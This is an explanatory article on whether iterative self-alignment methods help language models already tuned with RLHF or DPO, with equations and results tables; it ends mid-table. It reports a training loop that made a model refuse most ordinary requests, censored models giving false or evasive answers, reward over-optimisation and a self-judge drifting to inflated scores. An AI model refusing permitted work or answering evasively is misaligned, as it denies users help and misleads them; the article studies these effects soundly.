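# Why Self-Alignment Gains Fade on Models Already Tuned with RLHF or DPO, and What Limits Self-Elicitation of Latent Knowledge

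## What is iterative self-alignment, and why might it stop helping a tuned model?

Self-alignment means training a language model to follow instructions and values on data that the model itself wrote, judged, or both. Its appeal is mainly that human demonstrations and ratings are slow and expensive to collect, while a model can produce and grade answers in almost any quantity. In iterative self-alignment, each new version of the model supplies the training data for the next. This often improves a model fresh from pretraining. Its effect is much less clear on tuned models, which developers have already trained on human preferences and which include nearly every chatbot in public use.

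### From a pretrained model to a tuned one

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, adjusting its parameters on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes a model good at continuing text, which is not the same as following instructions. If a prompt asks how to boil an egg, the model may respond with a list of other cooking questions, because a web page could plausibly continue that way.

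One remedy is to put worked examples before the question, which needs no further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set the terms for this. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also contains examples, typically 10 to 100 in that paper. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, GPT-3 scored 81.5 zero-shot and 85.0 few-shot. The difference between the two scores, here 3.5 points, is the few-shot gap. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did, so larger pretrained models gained more from examples.

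The other remedy is more training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it further on people's preferences between answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this process turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors helped build a set of about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers for the SFT stage. They also ranked between four and nine model answers per prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, then adjusted the SFT model to earn higher predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Without the penalty, the model can learn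 to give odd answers that the reward model overrates.

The contractors liked the PPO model most, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, and plain GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time, so tuning did more for GPT-3 than examples in the prompt did. But this comparison doesn't show how much InstructGPT itself would have gained from examples.

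Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They began from the same goal as RLHF, high reward without straying far from a reference model, which has a known exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The best model, $\pi^{*}$, takes the reference model's probability for each answer to prompt $x$ and scales it up or down according to the reward $r$. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": a constant for each prompt makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choices, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends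 only on the difference between their rewards. The extra term therefore cancels, and each answer needs only this score:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares the two scores in each pair of answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+})-s_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

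$N$ is the number of comparisons in the dataset. In comparison $i$, $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^{+}$ is the answer people preferred and $y_i^{-}$ is the one they rejected. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Lowering the loss makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, with the largest adjustments on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

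The score $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward. Anyone who has both a DPO-tuned model and its reference model can compute it for any answer, so DPO produces a scoring function as a by-product.

DPO and RLHF have the same objective but do not always reach the same solution. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the derivation of DPO's loss drops a constraint, so DPO's solutions include all of RLHF's and some others. A result on a DPO-tuned model is therefore only suggestive for RLHF-tuned models.

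### The loop

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement by two properties: it runs without continuing human annotation, and later rounds build on earlier ones. Their definition leaves room for outside graders such as a separate reward model. Self-alignment is narrower, since the model itself has to write or judge the data. Most methods share the same skeleton:

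1. Assemble a set of prompts.
2. Have the current model answer them, often several times each or under a special prompt.
3. Score the answers and keep the good ones, or pair better answers with worse ones. Some methods skip this step.
4. Train the model on what remains, with SFT for single answers or DPO for pairs.
5. Start again with the new model.

One pass through the list is a round.

*Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024) is a plain instance, with no selection at all. It starts from the pretrained LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, and 7,500 prompts split between the rounds. For each batch the method draws four worked examples at random from a pool of 48. The model reads the examples, together with 16 written principles, and answers the prompts. Training then pushes the model to give those same answers to the bare prompts. In symbols, round $t$ minimises

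$$L_t(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t,\;y'\sim p_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x,\,I_t)}\big[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $P_t$ is that round's share of the prompts, $I_t$ the examples and $p_{\theta_t}$ the model at the start of the round. The examples $I_t$ are present when the model generates $y'$ and absent when it trains on $y'$. Whatever the model learns, it learns from that difference: it comes to do zero-shot what it could previously do only few-shot.

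Repeating the round makes sense if training also improves the model's few-shot answers, since the next round then has better material. In an early check, after one round on 3,000 prompts, the trained model's few-shot answers beat the pretrained model's 55% of the time, with GPT-4 as judge. This suggests improvement, but the margin is thin for a test of 101 prompts.

### Where the signal comes from

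A model learns nothing from training on its ordinary, unfiltered output. The training data has to be better than what the model usually produces, and three things could make it better.

*Step-On-Feet Tuning* relies on a richer prompt. Worked examples and written principles in the prompt draw out better answers, and training on those answers makes them the default. Critique and revision works similarly, with the model drafting an answer, criticising it against a list of principles and rewriting it. *Ultra-DPO* (2026), which reviews these families of methods, groups critique and revision with other ways of generating SFT data.

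In self-ranking, the model answers a prompt several times, grades its answers, and trains on the best ones or on pairs of better and worse answers. The grades can come from a scoring prompt or, in a DPO-tuned model, from the implicit reward. *Ultra-DPO* cites earlier work that adds such a stage after ordinary post-training. Self-ranking can work even if few-shot answers are no better than zero-shot ones, as long as filtering by the model's grades raises answer quality. The improvement available from this filtering is called the generation-verification gap.

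When confidence is the reward, the model doesn't have to judge its answers. The method rewards answers that the model already finds probable, or answers on which most of its samples agree. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses the simplest form, in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability, $\log\pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)$. In each round the model draws two answers to a prompt, and training shifts probability towards the likelier one. This process, called sharpening, can help only if confidence tracks correctness, which it does to a degree. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested 16 instruction-tuned models on factual questions and measured how spread out the probabilities were at the first token of the answer. The spread separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.6, confidence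 is a poor guide to correctness, and sharpening reinforces confident mistakes as well as correct answers.

Tuning probably does not affect these signals equally. It most directly affects the richer prompt, because SFT and RLHF build into the model much of what examples used to supply. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the related observation that RLHF particularly strengthens zero-shot ability. It is less obvious why tuning would ruin a model's ability to rank answers, and DPO even supplies a ready-made score. So if few-shot self-training failed on a tuned model, that alone would not be evidence against self-ranking.

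### The conjecture, and three claims it is easy to merge

*Step-On-Feet Tuning* conjectures in an appendix that its method may be unable to improve RLHF and DPO models because they are "very strong in both few-shot and zero-shot manner". The main text explains that once few-shot answers stop being better than zero-shot ones, the model is training on answers it could already give. In a short trial on a DPO-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, the overall score fell over three rounds, which seemed to support the conjecture.

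This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, a model can perform well both zero-shot and with examples yet still do better with examples, and the loop depends on the gap between the two. Second, closing that gap would explain why the model stops improving, but not why it gets worse. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* suggests two causes of decline in late rounds on pretrained models: a model that processes its own output can lose information but not add any, and repeated self-training removes the less likely answers.

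There are three separate claims here: that gains shrink from round to round, that gains are smaller when the starting model is already tuned, and that training makes the model worse than it was before.

Evidence from both untuned and tuned models supports the claim that gains shrink, but accuracy does not have to fall afterward. In *Better, Faster* (2026), Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-1.5B models were trained on their own solutions for five rounds and tested on medical questions after each. Under two older methods, STaR and ReST-EM, accuracy rose and then fell. Under the paper's own method, which gathers more of the hard examples, accuracy kept rising, but by less each round. The suspected cause of the falls was overfitting to easy problems, a fault of the data rather than a limit of the model.

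*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) also found that task difficulty matters. Its experiments used task sets on which the starting model's pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, ranged from 6% to 78%. Accuracy drifted down over the rounds on overly easy tasks, and became unstable and sometimes collapsed on overly hard ones. Where training did help, progress often slowed after the second round and levelled off well short of perfect accuracy. Most prompts are easier for a tuned model than for the pretrained model it came from, so perhaps gains fade on tuned models partly because researchers give them prompts that are too easy. If so, harder prompts would bring some of the gains back. This is an analogy, since the experiments varied the tasks and not the model's earlier training.

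Iterative self-alignment can also harm a model for reasons unrelated to the few-shot gap. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how repeated rounds of DPO can become unstable, especially if the preference labels are noisy or the reference model keeps changing. The model then over-optimises for a score that no longer matches quality.

Each claim needs its own test. Researchers can show that gains shrink by following one model through several rounds. To show that tuning reduces the gains, they have to run the same method with the same prompts on a pretrained model and on its tuned version. To show harm, they have to find that the final model scores below its own starting point by more than the benchmark's noise. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* conjectures in its appendix that tuned models will not gain, and reports a trial in which one tuned model got worse.

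### Latent knowledge

Another hope in the same appendix is that self-alignment might one day elicit a tuned model's latent knowledge, here meaning information the model holds but does not express in its ordinary answers. Self-elicitation means trying to draw out this knowledge using only the model's own signals, without outside labels.

The phrase "latent knowledge" also has an older, different use. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) take "latent" to mean hidden from the person who asks. Their example is a weather-reporting AI whose developers have readings for temperature, rain and wind but none for sunshine, so they cannot check what it reports about the sun. The difficulty is training an AI to report its beliefs honestly when nobody can grade the answer. A capital city that a model stores but fails to name is latent only in the first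 sense, because anyone can look it up. An observation in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies to both problems: relevant knowledge is often present in a model before the model expresses it reliably.

When a model gets a fact wrong, it may lack the fact or fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test to distinguish the two, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually reproduce it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the relation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet frontier models failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Missing facts were therefore the smaller problem for those models. Where a fact is missing, training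 the model on its own answers will not add it.

Other facts are stored in the model but rarely appear in its output. Sok and colleagues gave models only the first token of the correct answer, and this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. The hint came from the answer key, so the experiment measures what knowledge can be recovered, but not whether a model can recover it unaided. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model failed to produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts, although it scored that answer above every wrong candidate. A self-alignment loop cannot train on a correct answer that the model never generates.

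Training also suppresses some knowledge without removing it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied openly released models whose developers had trained them to avoid certain political subjects. The models mostly gave false or evasive answers on these subjects, but occasionally gave a correct one, which shows that the knowledge had survived. Putting worked examples in the prompt made truthful answers much more common, so these tuned models had a wide few-shot gap on these subjects. Ordinary chat on unrelated subjects also helped, so part of the effect came from merely filling the prompt with earlier conversation. When given their own false answers as if another model had written them, the models detected the falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did.

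## What happened when a DPO-tuned model was trained on its own few-shot answers?

*Step-On-Feet Tuning* reports the trial on a DPO-tuned model in one appendix table. The rest of the paper is about pretrained models, on which the same method worked for several rounds before some of the gains faded.

### The method

SOFT, as the method is called for short, repeats an older single-round procedure. In the single-round version, the pretrained model, with parameters $\theta_0$, writes all the training answers:

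$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\;y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,\,I)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

SOFT splits the prompts $P$ into batches and replaces $\theta_0$ with the current model, $\theta_t$. The evidence that training improves the model's few-shot answers is the 55% win rate mentioned earlier and a comparison on Vicuna Bench. GPT-4 judged the answers to the benchmark's 80 open-ended questions, and the trained model won 42, tied 8 and lost 30.

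The worked examples are the only new material in the loop, and the first set worked badly. Every prompt included the same five examples, two of which were refusals. By the third round, the model was refusing 60.4% of the prompts, usually with a statement about being an AI language model. For example, it told someone who wanted to build a guinea-pig enclosure that it lacked specific information about such enclosures.

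The remedy was to draw from the pool of 48 examples, only five of which were refusals. People wrote about half of the pool and ChatGPT the other half, and human annotators then revised it. With four random examples per batch, the refusal rate after three rounds fell to 23.4%. That is still more than twice the share of refusals in the pool, so the loop amplifies the patterns in its examples as well as copying them.

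SOFT also trains on easy prompts first. The pretrained model answers every prompt, and SOFT sorts the prompts by the perplexity of those answers, which is low when the model gave each token a high probability. Finally, SOFT has a rule for stopping early. One version gives the model a multiple-choice question with no basis for preferring any option, and stops training once the token that ends an answer becomes more likely than the least likely option. In a seven-round run, that token's probability jumped from 8.4% to 28.6% at round five, when the least likely option had a probability of 14.4%.

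### Results on pretrained models

The baseline was a single-round method with fixed examples, applied to the same LLaMA-2-7B. It scored 0.403 on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. With the new pool, the model scored 0.408 after one round, 0.456 after five and 0.474 after seven. The five-round model answered about 43 more questions correctly than the baseline, a difference that is probably not due to chance. Accuracy on HHH Eval, which tests whether a model picks the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers, rose only from 0.701 to 0.715 over the same five rounds.

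Written answers got worse in late rounds on at least some tests. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the seven-round run started at 4.26, peaked at 4.52 in round two and had dropped to 3.43 by round six. But on 101 AlpacaEval questions, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose with the length of the run, from 41.6% with three rounds to 45.5% with five and 50.5% with seven. The larger LLaMA-2-13B's HHH accuracy also peaked, rising from 0.728 to 0.761 before slipping to 0.743 by round five.

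*Step-On-Feet Tuning* gives two explanations for the late decline. The first, based on the data processing inequality, is that information is lost over the rounds, and the evidence is that answers grew longer and then shorter. The second is that less likely answers disappear. On one multiple-choice task, the combined probability of the ten least likely tokens fell from $3.8\times10^{-16}$ after round one to $1.5\times10^{-16}$ after round seven, although it rose between rounds three and five. A model would practically never produce tokens this improbable, so the drop is little evidence of how varied its answers are. The shortening is better evidence that something had gone wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause.

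### The trial on Tulu 2 DPO

The tuned model was the 7B version of Tulu 2 DPO, which the Allen Institute for AI built from LLaMA-2-7B. The table's caption refers to a five-round run, but the table covers only three rounds and includes only multiple-choice scores.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH overall | 0.774 | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.710 |
| Harmless | 0.879 | 0.844 | 0.810 | 0.758 |
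| Helpful | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.678 | 0.677 |
| Honest | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.639 | 0.623 |
| Other | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.570 | 0.563 | 0.578 | 0.563 |

The model's correct answers on HHH Eval appear to have fallen from 171 to 157 out of 221. The paper describes the benchmark only as having more than 200 tasks, but the decimals in the reported scores fit 58 questions on harmlessness, 59 on helpfulness, 61 on honesty and 43 others. Of the 14 correct answers lost, seven were about harmlessness, four about helpfulness and three about honesty. The change on TruthfulQA is about six questions out of 817.

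The model answered the same 221 questions each time, so the significance of the 6.3-point fall between the first and last scores depends on how many answers changed in either direction. If the total was below about 45, a net loss of 14 correct answers would pass the usual 5% significance test. Three rounds of fine-tuning could easily change fewer answers than that, so the decline is probably real, but the published table isn't enough to confirm it. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would be too strict. Each score near 0.77 has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, so the difference would have a standard error of about 4.2 points, and the fall would be only one and a half times that. The harmlessness result is less certain, since it rests on seven questions and stands out partly because it is the worst of four categories.

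The same arithmetic applies to the successes. The HHH gain on the pretrained model, from 0.701 to 0.715, is three questions.

The evidence is one training run on one model, which probably lost a few points on one benchmark. Other DPO-tuned models have improved by ranking their own answers, so DPO training does not in itself rule out improvement.

### Was there really no few-shot gap?

In the caption, *Step-On-Feet Tuning* attributes the decline to the model's "similar few-shot, zero-shot ability", but the paper reports no few-shot score for Tulu 2 DPO. Its comparison of few-shot answers before and after training used only the pretrained model. Getting a score for Tulu 2 DPO would have required only rerunning the benchmark with examples in the prompt.

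A closed gap would in any case explain a standstill and not a decline, and the objective shows why. Suppose the examples made no difference whatever to the answers. The average push on the parameters at the start of a round would then be

$$\sum_y p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_t}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\Big|_{\theta=\theta_t}=0$$

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one. Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. The model would drift only through sampling noise and through SOFT's sampling settings, which favour likelier tokens and so sharpen the distribution a little each round. But equal ability does not mean identical answers. Examples can change how a model writes without making its answers better, and training would then move the model towards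 the new manner of writing, with no guarantee that it is an improvement.

A related method, ISARA, gives some idea of how much the gap matters. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples*. It needs no written principles and starts from 64 question-and-answer pairs. In each round, the model writes new questions and answers each one with the most similar existing pairs as examples. The method then removes near-duplicates and very short texts, and trains the model on the remaining new pairs and the original 64.

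ISARA improved with repetition. Two rounds of 512 new pairs each cut LLaMA-7B's rate of harmful answers to 5.6%, compared with 12.8% for a single round of 1,024. All the starting models were pretrained ones: four sizes of Meta's OPT, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. ISARA therefore offers no evidence about tuned models. For the OPT models, however, Guo and colleagues did report the few-shot score that is missing for Tulu. These are the percentages of harmful answers:

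| Starting model | No examples | With retrieved examples | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 29.5 | 31.5 | 34.9 | 22.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 34.8 | 15.3 | 21.9 | 18.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 26.9 | 11.7 | 17.7 | 10.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 31.9 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 9.2 |

The three larger models ended within about three points of where examples alone had put them before any training, as expected if the loop mainly turns few-shot behaviour into zero-shot behaviour. Examples made the smallest model slightly worse, and so did the first round of training, which also fits this explanation. But the second round improved the model, bringing its rate well below where it started, which does not fit. The original 64 pairs stayed in the training data throughout and may have contributed to this recovery.

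### Do examples still help tuned models?

Few-shot examples mostly don't help recent models with mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The apparent benefit of examples came largely from a grading error on GSM8K. The usual script takes the last number in the output as the answer, but models prompted without examples had followed an instruction to put the answer in a box. After they corrected the script, zero-shot prompting matched or beat prompting with eight retrieved examples for most recent models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with filler usually made little difference.

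The older instruction-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, however, still gained significantly from examples in mathematics. Tulu 2 DPO comes from the same pretrained model, although it was tuned differently and the missing measurement concerns harmlessness. This result is the closest available substitute for that measurement, and it counts against the caption's claim.

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found a much larger gap. They gave each model 20 attempts per GSM8K question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. Without examples, the tuned LLaMA3-70B trailed its pretrained version by 32.7 points, which puts it at about 58%. With eight examples it reached 91.5%. A model this capable seems unlikely to fail all 20 attempts on four in ten grade-school problems, and the grading error that Cheng and colleagues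 corrected could produce this pattern. The paper also sampled the two versions differently, so the gap between them may not be due to tuning alone.

Outside mathematics, few-shot examples sometimes help and sometimes hurt. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five tuned models sort 200 news articles into four categories and scored them by F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.84 to 0.90 with eight examples. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 0.91 to 0.64 with two, even after a correction for answers that the grading script had misread. Correct examples can also lower accuracy when they don't resemble the question. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, edited the examples in a sentiment test, for instance changing "I can say" to "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. The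 examples were still correct, but accuracy fell, in some cases below the zero-shot score.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are the most disputed case. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five of them high-quality worked solutions to problems similar to the one they had to solve. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, one solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models often treated the new problem as if it were the example and copied steps that didn't apply.

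By contrast, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found that reasoning models improve with more examples. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128. The comparison did not include a zero-shot condition, so both findings could be true. The choice of examples may also matter. Chung and colleagues found that on reasoning tasks, the most similar questions made worse examples than dissimilar or unselected ones, and the AIME experiment retrieved similar questions. ISARA's retrieval step, which worked for harmlessness, might therefore hurt performance on mathematics.

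*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported large few-shot gains for reasoning models, but the baselines look faulty. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 10% on AIME 2024 without examples and 43% with them. Without examples, many answers contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, so the examples may simply have made the models start reasoning.

The gap also depends on what the examples contain. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on choosing the right call to a software tool. It succeeded 42% of the time unaided, and every time when the prompt included an expert's response to the same request. A tuned model can thus have a very large few-shot gap, but here the prompt practically contained the answer, which SOFT's four random examples don't provide. None of these experiments measured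 the gap on general helpfulness and harmlessness, where Tulu got worse. The experiments on censored models described earlier come closest, and in those, examples helped a great deal on the forbidden subjects.

### Did the examples teach a weaker style?

A rival explanation is that training on the pool made Tulu's writing worse. The pool was good enough to improve a raw pretrained model, but Tulu started at 0.774 on HHH, well above anything SOFT had achieved with LLaMA-2-7B. Some of the pool's examples are clumsy. In one, a user asks "Why did I plant the weed?" and the answer discusses the legal status of cannabis. The refusal problem had already shown how strongly the loop reproduces such flaws.

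Other experiments show this kind of damage. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical answers without reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its responses became almost a third shorter. This case is harsher than Tulu's because the answers came from outside the model, but the mechanism would be the same. Training pulls a model towards the form of the data, even where its own form was better. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, describe a similar pressure when a model learns from a version of itself that has seen a reference solution. The solution differs from the model's own in phrasing and approach, which pushes the model to change even correct steps. In their experiments, the training still helped overall despite this pressure.

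How the model trains on its prompted answers also matters. In SOFT, the model imitates finished answers it wrote with examples in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues had the model answer the bare prompt while a copy with the expert's response in its prompt corrected it token by token. With this method, Olmo's accuracy rose to 43.7%. On the tool task, imitating finished answers did consistently worse than token-by-token correction, though still better than ordinary fine-tuning on the expert responses. Even after token-by-token correction, the trained model sometimes opened with "Following the example..." when there was no example.

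Tulu's scores only partly fit the style explanation. Its final HHH total of 157 equals the pretrained model's total after three easy-to-hard rounds, as if both had settled at the level of the pool. But Tulu ended six questions ahead of the pretrained model on harmlessness and six behind on helpfulness, and its TruthfulQA score stayed at least 8.9 points above the pretrained 7B model's best. If the pool was overwriting Tulu's behaviour, it had done so very unevenly after three rounds.

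Weaker style is still the better of the two explanations, because it would explain a decline, whereas a missing gap would explain only a lack of improvement. A third possibility is that any further supervised fine-tuning erodes what DPO taught, whatever the training data. The trial had no control for this, such as training Tulu for three rounds on answers it wrote without few-shot examples. If harmlessness fell just as far in that control, neither the pool nor the few-shot gap would be the cause.

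## How far can a tuned model improve by ranking its own answers?

Self-ranking needs only answers that differ in quality and scores that track the difference better than chance, not a few-shot gap. Two research teams tried it on models that already had preference training, and both got clear improvements over at least two rounds.

### Models that grade their own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for this work in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading, selected because the grades agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. They paired the best answer with the worst and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Fine-tuning on good answers alone did not help.

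The main test in this literature is AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each of 805 prompts with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. The three models in the series scored 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44%. The paper counts these as three iterations, but the first model had only the initial fine-tuning, so the gain came from two rounds of self-ranking.

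The average answer also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. Later papers therefore report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of paired answers rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the two rounds, although no new grading examples entered the training data. The initial grading examples had raised agreement much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

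Llama 2 70B had no preference training before the loop began. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) started from a tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They suspected that self-rewarding stalls because it trains the model to answer better but not to judge better. So they added a step in which the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. They then added these ranked pairs of judgements to the DPO data, alongside the pairs of answers.

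Each round had 5,000 new prompts, with seven answers per prompt and 11 judgements per answer. To stop answers from growing, Wu and colleagues took the shortest of the answers with near-top scores as the winner, and the longest of those with near-bottom scores as the loser. Before the first round they also fine-tuned the model on grading examples built from human rankings. These are the length-controlled win rates, in per cent, with ordinary self-rewarding for comparison:

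| | Start | After grading examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | 22.92 | 25.47 | 27.85 | 32.66 | 35.45 | 39.44 |
| Self-Rewarding with length control | 22.92 | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 |

A tuned model gained 14 points from four rounds of training on its own answers and judgements. Round four added more than round one, so the gains did not shrink steadily. Answers stayed about 2,000 characters long, so longer answers don't explain the result. Ordinary self-rewarding added 10 points, but only 0.6 of them came in the last round.

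It is less clear that judging the judgements made the difference. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder and mostly technical questions, Meta-Rewarding scored 29.1% and ordinary self-rewarding 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points. When judging answers, the two final models also agreed with GPT-4 about equally often, 79.3% and 78.4% of the time excluding ties.

The added step, in which the model compares two judgements, also became biased toward high scores. The model went from picking the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time to 98%. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, and when nearly all grades are close to the maximum, they can't be used to tell good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

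None of these experiments ran the same loop on a pretrained model and its tuned version, but a rough comparison is possible. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran ordinary self-rewarding for four rounds on Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning only, also with 5,000 prompts a round and seven answers to each. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% to 19.9%, a gain of 11 points, compared with 10 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The difference is larger in the odds of winning, which grew 2.6-fold for this model and 1.6-fold for the Instruct model. The model versions, the length control and the GPT-4 judges all differed, so I read this only as a sign that tuning with RLHF or DPO doesn't remove the gain from self-ranking, though it may reduce it.

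The same experiments may help explain why Tulu 2 DPO got worse. Wang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning of an untuned model on the answers it had rated highest. Its win rate rose from 8.7% to 9.6% in two rounds, then fell to 6.6% by the fourth, even though these answers had been filtered and Tulu's had not. Training a model to imitate its own finished answers may be a poor way to improve it, whether or not it has already been tuned.

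### The score that DPO leaves behind

*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct counterexample to the conjecture in *Step-On-Feet Tuning*. Its method, DICE, starts from a DPO-tuned model and ranks that model's answers by the implicit reward, so it needs no grading prompt.

The implicit reward follows from the goal that RLHF and DPO share. For a prompt $x$, that goal is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

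$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The formula for $\pi^{*}$ given earlier, with $Z(x)$ as the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one, turns this into

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the same for every model. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^{*}$, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The best model is therefore $\pi^{*}$, and solving its formula for the reward gives the implicit reward $s_\theta(x,y)$ as before. An answer scores well if DPO training made it more likely.

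Chen and colleagues tested DICE on Zephyr-7B-beta, which is built on Mistral 7B, and on Llama-3-8B-DPO. Both models had been through DPO on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data. In each round the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards formed a pair. DPO training then used the current model as the new reference. Some of the original UltraFeedback pairs went into the mix: half of the training data for Zephyr and a tenth for Llama. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the same loop with the grading prompt from *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, were:

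| Starting model | Source of scores | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Implicit reward | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 |
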